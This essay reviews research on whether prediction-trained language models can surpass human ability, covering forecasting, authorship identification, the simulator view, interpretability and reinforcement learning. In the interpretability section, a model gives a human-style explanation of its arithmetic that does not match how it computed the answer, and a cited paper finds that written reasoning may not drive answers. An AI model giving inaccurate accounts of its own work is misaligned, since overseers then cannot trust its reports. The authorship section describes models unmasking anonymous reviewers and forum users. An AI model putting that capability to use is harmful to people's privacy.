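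Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) ran new experiments for *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, so the models could not have remembered the results. Three models proposed and programmed 288 changes to solutions for eight machine-learning tasks, and five models predicted how each change would affect the score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.49$), though this ranged from 94% on one task to 39% on another. The study did not compare the models with people, and the models could reason at length before answering.

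Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When a score improved by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. A good predictor with incomplete information should do this. If, given what it knows, a change is equally likely to add 2 or nothing, its best estimate is 1. For a predictor that always gives the average outcome consistent with what it knows, the slope of predictions against results equals $R^2$. That would be 0.49 for Opus 5.5, but its actual slope was 0.61, so its predictions were slightly too extreme.

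GPT-4 predicted the results of social science experiments well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had it answer as many different Americans would, then compared the simulated answers between the groups in each experiment. Across 70 survey experiments, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, notes that many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so some of the others may have been in it. *Can large language models help predict results*, by Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), tested predictions for a single large study of emotion and gender. The correlation with the real results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87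 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

These results are weaker evidence about modelling the world, because the outcomes are things that people say. Sutton, who denies that language models can predict what will happen, grants that they can predict what people will say. Predictions can also correlate highly with the actual results and still get the size of effects wrong. Bansal and colleagues mention that models overestimate effects in social science.

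Training on outcomes can improve such predictions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of AI research ideas with known results and let it search for papers. On new pairs of ideas about language processing, the model chose the more successful idea 64.4% of the time and beat 25 experts by a large margin. However, this training rewarded the model directly for predicting results, which ordinary text prediction does only occasionally.

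Forecasting tournaments cover a much wider range of events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models of the time apparently beat the human crowd on a forecasting site but did significantly worse than expert forecasters.

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) used models with up to 8 billion weights and linked high perplexity on a new abstract with findings that surprise scientists and go on to change their field. If such a model had a better theory than the field, it should have predicted some of these findings better than the scientists did. Instead, its predictions seem close to those of the people whose writing it was trained on.

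### Models that have read nothing recent

Yudkowsky and Soares's imaginary model of 1601 suggests a stricter test, which is to train a model only on text from before a certain year and see whether it predicts later discoveries better than people of that time did.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes several suitable models. TypewriterLM has 7 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. Ranke-4B is a set of models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. ChronoGPT has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, which its developers built so that a forecasting model couldn't have read about the future.

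Tests of these historical models have had other purposes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested TypewriterLM with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The researchers treat correct answers about events after 1913 as a sign that later text had leaked into the training data, so their test would count real foresight as contamination.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) measured how well a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off predicted histories compiled later. Relative to a modern model, it did worse on accounts of later years. But other models trained on old texts showed a similar pattern even when their data didn't stop in 1840, and the paper interprets the measure as reflecting how much of a year's record was in a model's training data. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Talkie-1930, a base model with 13 billion weights, did best when the test scored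 the probabilities that models gave to authentic answers from the period.

Models trained only on text from before a discovery could take a BrainBench-style test of foresight. In 1919, astronomers used an eclipse to measure how much the Sun bends starlight. Newton's theory implies about 0.87 arcseconds, and the theory Einstein completed in 1915 implies 1.75. One could give a model whose training text ends in 1913 two versions of the eclipse report, one with each result, and see which has the lower perplexity. Since a guess would be right half the time, the test would need many discoveries. Failure would be weak evidence that language models lack foresight, because Meta trained Llama 3 on about 280 times as much text as TypewriterLM.

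### Naming the author

The author is another hidden cause of a text, and current models are very good at identifying authors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access, a list of candidates or other writing samples. In 2024, by comparison, *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* had GPT-4 Turbo choose from lists of 10 or 20 people.

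The most convincing results come from 15,136 peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names became public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the correct reviewer 55% of the time, while a random guess from the full list of 3,342 reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time. The model also named the user behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

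The model identified people more often when it had probably read more of their writing. Fable 5.2 identified 2% of comments by Reddit users who had not posted in that forum in the past year, but 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts. The researchers also gave it only the names of the ICML reviewers and asked it to rate how familiar each one was. It then identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and none by people it rated as unknown.

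Some clues are easy to use. Among reviews that journals had published, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of the others. Topic matters too. For 34 recent papers, five keywords were enough for Opus 5.5 to name one of the authors 12% of the time, the title and abstract 53%, and the full text 76%. (The difference may exaggerate how much the full text adds, since only with the full text did the researchers ask who the author was. Otherwise they asked for two people who work on the problem.)

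But wording also matters. When another model rewrote a set of private reviews to disguise their style, the accuracy of two models fell from about 41% to about 15%.

All of these models had training beyond next-token prediction, and the main results compare them with each other, not with people. A researcher might recognise a close colleague's review just as easily, but no researcher could know thousands of other reviewers that well. The models' advantage therefore probably comes from having read more people's writing, not from greater insight into any one person.

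A model can infer traits such as the age or occupation of a writer it has never read before. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even fairly simple programs can infer sensitive attributes from Reddit comments, and *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) calls this ability well established in language models. In the latter paper's own experiment, however, six leading models misjudged an author's age in a case chosen to go against the stereotype. Log loss can reward such stereotypes, because an assumption that is right for most writers lowers the average loss even if it raises the loss on everyone else. We would need people's scores on the same texts to find out whether models judge traits better than people do.

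### Why recognising a writer lowers the loss

Pretraining rewards a model for recognising authors even when the document doesn't name them, because different people would continue the same text differently. Suppose half of all writers spell "colour" with a u 95% of the time and the other half leave it out 95% of the time. A model that can't tell the two groups apart has an average loss of 1 bit on the spelling. If it can tell from an earlier "whilst" which group the writer belongs to, its average loss is 0.29 bits.

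The same applies to individuals, and the cost of not knowing who is writing turns out to be small for a predictor that knows everyone's habits. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that reviewer $k$ writes the review $x$, and suppose that all 3,342 reviewers are equally likely. The predictor can average over them:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{3342}\sum_k p_k(x) \ge \frac{p_a(x)}{3342}$$

where $a$ is the actual reviewer. Taking logarithms gives

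$$-\log_2 P(x) \le -\log_2 p_a(x) + 11.7$$

So this predictor loses at most 11.7 bits more on the whole review than one given the reviewer's identity from the start, however long the review is. As the text continues, the average gives more weight to the reviewers whose habits fit it. For a predictor that never infers who is writing, the extra loss keeps growing. If knowing the reviewer would save 0.05 bits per token, that predictor loses an extra 50 bits over 1,000 tokens.

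Training therefore rewards a model for learning the habits of many writers and how to recognise them. However, a model could do this by knowing how people write, without understanding why they write that way. It can also use this knowledge to imitate particular writers. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the forum. Of the accounts that the model both called familiar and could identify from real comments, it recognised 45% from at least one of its own imitations.

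### What the text leaves out

A predictor can't recover something that has left no trace in the text. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) points out that what people write depends on more than the words before it. It also depends on facts, events, intentions and other circumstances that the text may not mention. A training document shows the model one continuation that somebody wrote under those circumstances, and not how likely the alternatives were. The best a model can do is to average over the circumstances that fit the text:

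$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\,P(w \mid c, z)$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $w$ is the next token and $z$ stands for whatever the text leaves out.

Text can leave out differences between the situations that produced it. Suppose that in one town, everybody has a box with equal numbers of red and blue balls. In another, half the boxes contain only red balls and the other half only blue ones. Each person draws one ball and writes down its colour. Both towns produce the same text, half "red" and half "blue". The lowest possible loss is 1 bit per person in either town, and no amount of data or intelligence can reveal which town a text came from.

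Now suppose that everyone puts the ball back, draws again and writes down both colours. In the first town the two colours match half the time, and in the second they always match. A predictor can learn from this that each box in the second town contains only one colour, and its loss on the second draw there falls to zero. Mixture identifiability is the statistical term for whether data can reveal such differences.

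The example helps explain the results on authors. A Reddit user with 500 posts is like a box with 500 recorded draws, while someone who has never posted is like a box with none. Similarly, a model can learn about an experiment from other studies that depend on the same fact about the brain, but a result unrelated to anything in the literature is like the first draw from a new box.

Even with two draws, the text doesn't show why the boxes in the second town contain only one colour. Somebody may have sorted the balls, or a factory may have made them that way. If both explanations predict the same text, they have the same loss, so training doesn't favour the true one.

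This limit, like the bound on recovering dropped pronouns, applies to expert readers as much as to models. Including more of the circumstances in the text helps, which is one reason to give a model documents to search or tools to use.

It is hard to say how close today's models are to the limit. In BrainBench, models with 7 billion weights did about as well as much larger ones, and Phi-3, with 3.8 billion, reached 82.5%. The remaining results may be impossible to predict from the abstracts, perhaps because some findings were flukes. Or these models may all have learned much the same things from similar text, in which case a more capable model should do better on a new set of abstracts.

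## Whether the ability comes from copying human reasoning, and what later training adds

In BrainBench, models picked out the real abstract without writing any reasoning, whereas chatbots usually answer a hard question by first writing out steps that look much like a person's. In the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano asked how these two kinds of performance are related. A model might do its most useful work *in order to* predict what a person will say, or it might do that work *by* predicting what a person would say, reaching good conclusions because it copies steps that work for people.

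Christiano proposed a test in which a model predicts the outcome of a news story, first directly and then by predicting what a person would write while thinking through the same question step by step. If the step-by-step forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. If the direct forecast is better, the model is using knowledge that the human steps leave out.

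Writing in 2023, he thought each method had advantages. Models have learned a lot about how news stories go that people have never put into words, which helps with direct forecasts. But he thought imitating human steps was the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work.

Small networks matched neuroscientists on BrainBench without writing out any reasoning. The model that learned about Abreu and colleagues' invented world, however, combined facts much better when it wrote down the intermediate step.

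Writing out steps may also improve a model's forecast simply because it gives the model more computation. To answer "17 × 24 =" directly, a network has to finish the calculation in one pass through its layers. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it gets many more passes and only has to add two numbers at the end. That would help even if no person had ever multiplied this way. A fairer test would also have the model write out steps that no person would use, to see whether they help as much.

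Whether a model mostly copies human reasoning affects how far it could surpass the people who wrote its training text. If it does, it could still work faster than people and in far more fields, but it would have trouble where human methods fail. It wouldn't have that limit if it predicted outcomes by its own methods, though people might find it harder to get those methods to produce useful text.

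### The simulator view

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed calling a model trained only on prediction a "simulator", and the characters and events in its text "simulacra". Janus compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking an exam but aren't judged by the student's answers. Similarly, one network can write a good answer after one prompt and a bad answer after another, or write two characters in a scene with opposite aims.

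On this view, a predictor can write characters with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. Even a very able predictor may write like a mediocre author if such an author is the most likely source of the text so far. Janus mentions someone who got a correct answer from GPT-3 by telling it to simulate a much smarter version of itself. Passing a test with one prompt can therefore show that a model has an ability, but failing it doesn't show that the ability is missing.

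Janus also argues that a model trained on recorded behaviour can do better than the best behaviour in the records. One example is the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict actions from recorded attempts at a task and how well each one went. Suppose the records are random walks on a map. One walk goes straight from A to B and then wanders off, and another wanders to B and then goes straight to C. If asked for a short route from A to C, the network can join the two direct parts, even though no recorded walk took that route.

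This depends on labels that show how good each attempt was. Human text contains some, such as exam marks and reviews, but none that mark text as better than any person could write. A model asked for such text has to extrapolate, as it does when given the heading that announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

To get hard answers from a model, Janus recommends having it write out the process of finding them, which is close to Christiano's second option. Some people had suggested asking for an article from the distant future that solves the problem. Janus thinks this would work badly for a model with limited computing power, because articles don't present conclusions in the order people find them. If the model writes an answer too early, the rest of the text may only rationalise it.

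Yudkowsky and Janus agree on most of what matters for the ceiling argument, although Yudkowsky's essay ends with the sentence "GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors", which sounds like a rejection of Janus's view. Both distinguish the network (Yudkowsky's actress, Janus's simulator) from the character it writes, and both think the network can be far more capable than the character.

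Janus and Yudkowsky differ partly in what they expect inside the network. Yudkowsky thinks most of the work is inferring who is writing and why. Janus's term "simulator" suggests a network that runs a copy of the writer forward, but the definition doesn't require a detailed copy. It covers any model that learns to predict and then writes by sampling one token after another, and Janus expects such a model to fill in details only as the text requires them.

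The actress also has a mind and aims of her own behind the role, but Janus argues against assuming that a network trained only on prediction has anything similar. During training, the network's predictions don't affect the text it sees next, so training doesn't reward it for steering events. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's analogy only if we take the actress literally, and he uses her only to show that someone can act out errors without being prone to them.

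One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay objected that its title is a claim about what GPT models are, while its argument only shows that their training *task* is prediction. That seems right. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out how it predicts.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the steps Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to reach an answer. They built a second network that approximates the original using 30 million "features", units that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. They used this second network to identify which features led to a given answer, then suppressed or swapped those features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

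To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and gets a sum near 92. The other uses a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the tracing showed that the model had used the same two parallel paths to produce its answer in this conversation. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to give explanations by simulating those in its training text, whereas it learned to add because training rewarded correct sums. In Christiano's terms, the model explained the sum by predicting what a person would say, but calculated it with a method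 the network had developed in order to predict well.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature helps the model predict an observation's end time from its start time and the length of earlier observations.

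The person who wrote the *Polymer* citation probably copied the year from the journal without doing any addition. So the model predicts the text with a calculation that the writer didn't need. Earlier evidence for this came mostly from toy data. This example comes from ordinary text and a model that people used every day, although the sum is easy for anyone.

### When the method looks human

Other parts of the study found methods that look much more human. In one case, the model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about in a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right of her abdomen, high blood pressure and a mild headache. It suggested visual disturbances. Nobody had mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active inside the model, along with features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When Lindsey and colleagues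 suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. A doctor might reason similarly. In another case, about a man with signs of heart failure, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses.

The model also planned rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it started the next line, and the planned word affected the words leading up to it. This is relevant to Yudkowsky's rap battle because it shows that a network can do some of the planning for a line before it writes any of it. The researchers found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

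A model may use a human-like method without having copied it from people. Researchers have also found small transformers that learned to carry digits from training only on sums. Their training data contained no explanations of carrying, so they must have found the method because it suits the problem. The diagnosis could be similar, since inferring the disease first helps predict further symptoms from a few known ones. But Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on many accounts of how doctors reason, so we can't tell from the finished network whether it copied their method or found it because it suits the problem.

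The study has other limits. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes. The network they trace only approximates the real one. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had further training after next-token prediction, so the study can't show which stage produced each method. It does show that one model can use human-like and quite unhuman methods side by side, so the answer to Christiano's question probably depends on the task.

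The model's account of its addition also shows a problem with his test, since a model can write human steps without using them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) studied this in models trained to reason before answering, with only the final answer scored. One of its measures uses a second model to check whether the written reasoning points clearly to one answer. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to ensure that the reasoning is clear in this way or that it affects the answer. Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer can't be the source of the ability, even if it looks human.

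### What reinforcement learning rewards

Those models learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running tests on code. Training then makes the tokens in successful answers more likely and those in failed answers less likely. If $V(x, y)$ is 1 when answer $y$ to problem $x$ passes the check and 0 when it fails, the model's aim in training is to maximise

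$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[V(x, y)\right]$$

where the problems come from a training set and the answers come from the model itself.

This removes the main reason to expect a ceiling at human ability, because $J$ does not depend on what people would write. Log loss penalises a model for answering a medical question correctly more often than people do, but a program that checks answers against the correct one would reward the model for this.

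*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as central to the reasoning systems of 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated what it adds, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In their conference slides, they call it the key to the success of reasoning models and list medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, as examples of what such models can do.

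Today's strongest results in mathematics and programming come from systems trained with both prediction and reinforcement learning, so these results alone don't show how far either method can go by itself. A network that began reinforcement learning with random weights would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. To separate the effects of the two methods, researchers compare a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning.

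### Counting success over many attempts

A comparison of single answers nearly always favours the model with reinforcement learning. But the base model may be able to solve the same problems and just do it rarely. To check, Yue and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of solving the problem is

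$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The expected share of the test that each model solves is as follows.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
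| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the test if it has enough attempts and there is a way to recognise the right answer.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

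More attempts also mean more chances to guess. Many of these studies use problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics problems, and for 5 of 6 on the AIME, leaving out one unclear case. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because code has to pass every test.

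Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already had, and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. They also tried raising the temperature of the trained models to make their answers as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly but didn't close the gap at large $k$.

Their direct evidence that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions is weaker. They found that the base model had low perplexity on 16 of those solutions for each of two problems. But perplexity is an average over tokens, and a solution can depend on a few of them. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each of ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution. Those ten tokens add only 0.1 bits to the average loss per token, but the chance that the base model writes all ten is 1 in $10^{30}$.

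Even if the base model sets the limit, that limit could be above human ability. Some of the solutions that a base model writes once in a thousand attempts could be better than anything the people who wrote its training text would have produced. Reinforcement learning could then make those solutions common. So Yue and colleagues' result gives little support to the ceiling argument, and it makes the abilities that come from prediction more important.

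Another kind of training did raise the limit. Yue and colleagues tested a model that had learned to predict solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it beat the base model at every number of attempts they tried. This training is also next-token prediction, but on text written by a model instead of by people. The result shows that a model can learn new methods by predicting text that contains them.

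### The case for new abilities

One argument that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model is that when every attempt at a problem fails, no answer is better than the others, so training has nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets eight attempts each time the problem comes up, there is only a 0.8% chance that any of them succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns least from the problems that most require new methods. The paper claims that a curriculum, which controls the order of problems in training, can overcome this obstacle.

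*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can learn to solve problems it almost never solves at first by training on easier ones, because getting better at each step lets it complete longer chains of steps. Suppose a hard problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts have only a 0.02% chance of including a success. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the hard problem in 12% of attempts, although it never got a reward for that problem during training.

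The curriculum paper proposes that training has moved a model's limit if the model can now solve problems that the base model couldn't solve in the same large number of attempts. The limit has clearly moved in the 20-step example. Someone could say that this model has no new skill, since it could already do each step, but the test doesn't depend on how "skill" is defined.

NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the company's 2025 method, ProRL, showed that more steps of reinforcement learning could expand what models can solve. After thousands of steps, though, the gains shrank, and the models sometimes got worse. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, instead increases the number of attempts at each problem, so a rare success is more likely to turn up. Yue and colleagues had tried this on a smaller scale, going from 8 attempts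 to 32. The trained model improved slightly at large $k$, but the base model still overtook it. They left open whether much more training would change the result.

So the two sides contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Yue and colleagues tested particular models after a limited amount of training, and found that the training narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. That doesn't show that every form of reinforcement learning must do so. AlphaZero went far beyond its starting point, although it played an enormous number of board games, where exact feedback takes little computation.

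### Which words make the difference

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) looked within the text for the difference between a base model with 4 billion weights and the same model after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on a single attempt, and the trained model solved 19.3%.

The researchers then combined the two models. Wherever both models rated the same token most likely, they sampled the next token from the base model, and where the models disagreed, they used the trained model's choice. They used the trained model's choice at only about 4% of positions, but the combination solved 18.4% of the problems, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

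One of those tokens is "Alright". The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model's openings vary. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" produced about a third of the gain, raising its accuracy to 13.2%. This fits the simulator view quite well. The word seems to make the base model write like someone working patiently through a problem, which works better than its default writing.

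But the opening accounts for less than the later choices do. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, the result was 14.7%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules, to make the model check its work, didn't reproduce the benefit either. Nor did a method that makes the base model more likely to produce whole answers to which it already assigns a high probability. That method improved results by 2 to 4 percentage points on an easier set of problems, but brought no consistent gain on the AIME.

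The last result shows a limit to low-temperature gains like those in the chess experiments. On hard mathematics, the base model's most likely choice at the decisive points is often wrong, and the model needs further training to find a better one.

The figure of 4% can understate how much the trained model contributes. The combined model's answers average 6,217 tokens, so about 250 tokens per answer come from the trained model, and each one affects everything that follows. The trained model also has to run at every step to find where the two models disagree. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can do most of the writing when the trained model makes the important choices, but not that the base model could have made those choices itself.

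The combination kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that ordinary reinforcement learning loses some solutions that a model could otherwise find. The loss isn't always visible with fewer attempts. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 40% of the problems and the base model 30%.

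These results also affect the answer to Christiano's question for current systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that reasoning behaviours arise spontaneously in reinforcement learning. But several studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found that base models already backtrack and check their work, and phrases such as "Alright" and "Wait" come from people thinking aloud. Most likely, models begin with reasoning copied from human text, and reinforcement learning then selects whatever leads to correct answers. It rewards useful steps that a person wouldn't write, which log loss discourages. More reinforcement learning should therefore make models' reasoning less like ours, although these experiments didn't measure that.

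### Whether the question is now academic

A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* wrote that the topic was becoming less relevant because developers now train models on text that other models wrote, on human ratings and in many other ways. The reviewer called the abilities of a hypothetical model trained only to predict human text "academic in 2024", but still thought the question was good practice for harder ones.

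On the question of whether AI systems will stop at the human level, the reviewer is largely right. The ceiling argument assumes that people wrote the text and that training only rewards matching it, and neither assumption is true of the systems developers now build. Even a proof that prediction alone stops at human ability wouldn't show that these systems stop there.

But developers still start with next-token prediction, and that training determines which problems a model solves often enough for reinforcement learning to reward its solutions. If Yue and colleagues are right about current methods, it also determines which problems the finished system can solve at all. If the other side is right, a strong base model helps, but reinforcement learning can teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

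Prediction also matters more where no program can quickly check the answers, as with a theory of a new disease or a forecast of next year's election. Developers have less to reward in these areas, so a model has to rely more on what it learned from text. How much a model learns about medicine from prediction therefore still matters in practice, even if the same question about competition mathematics now matters much less.
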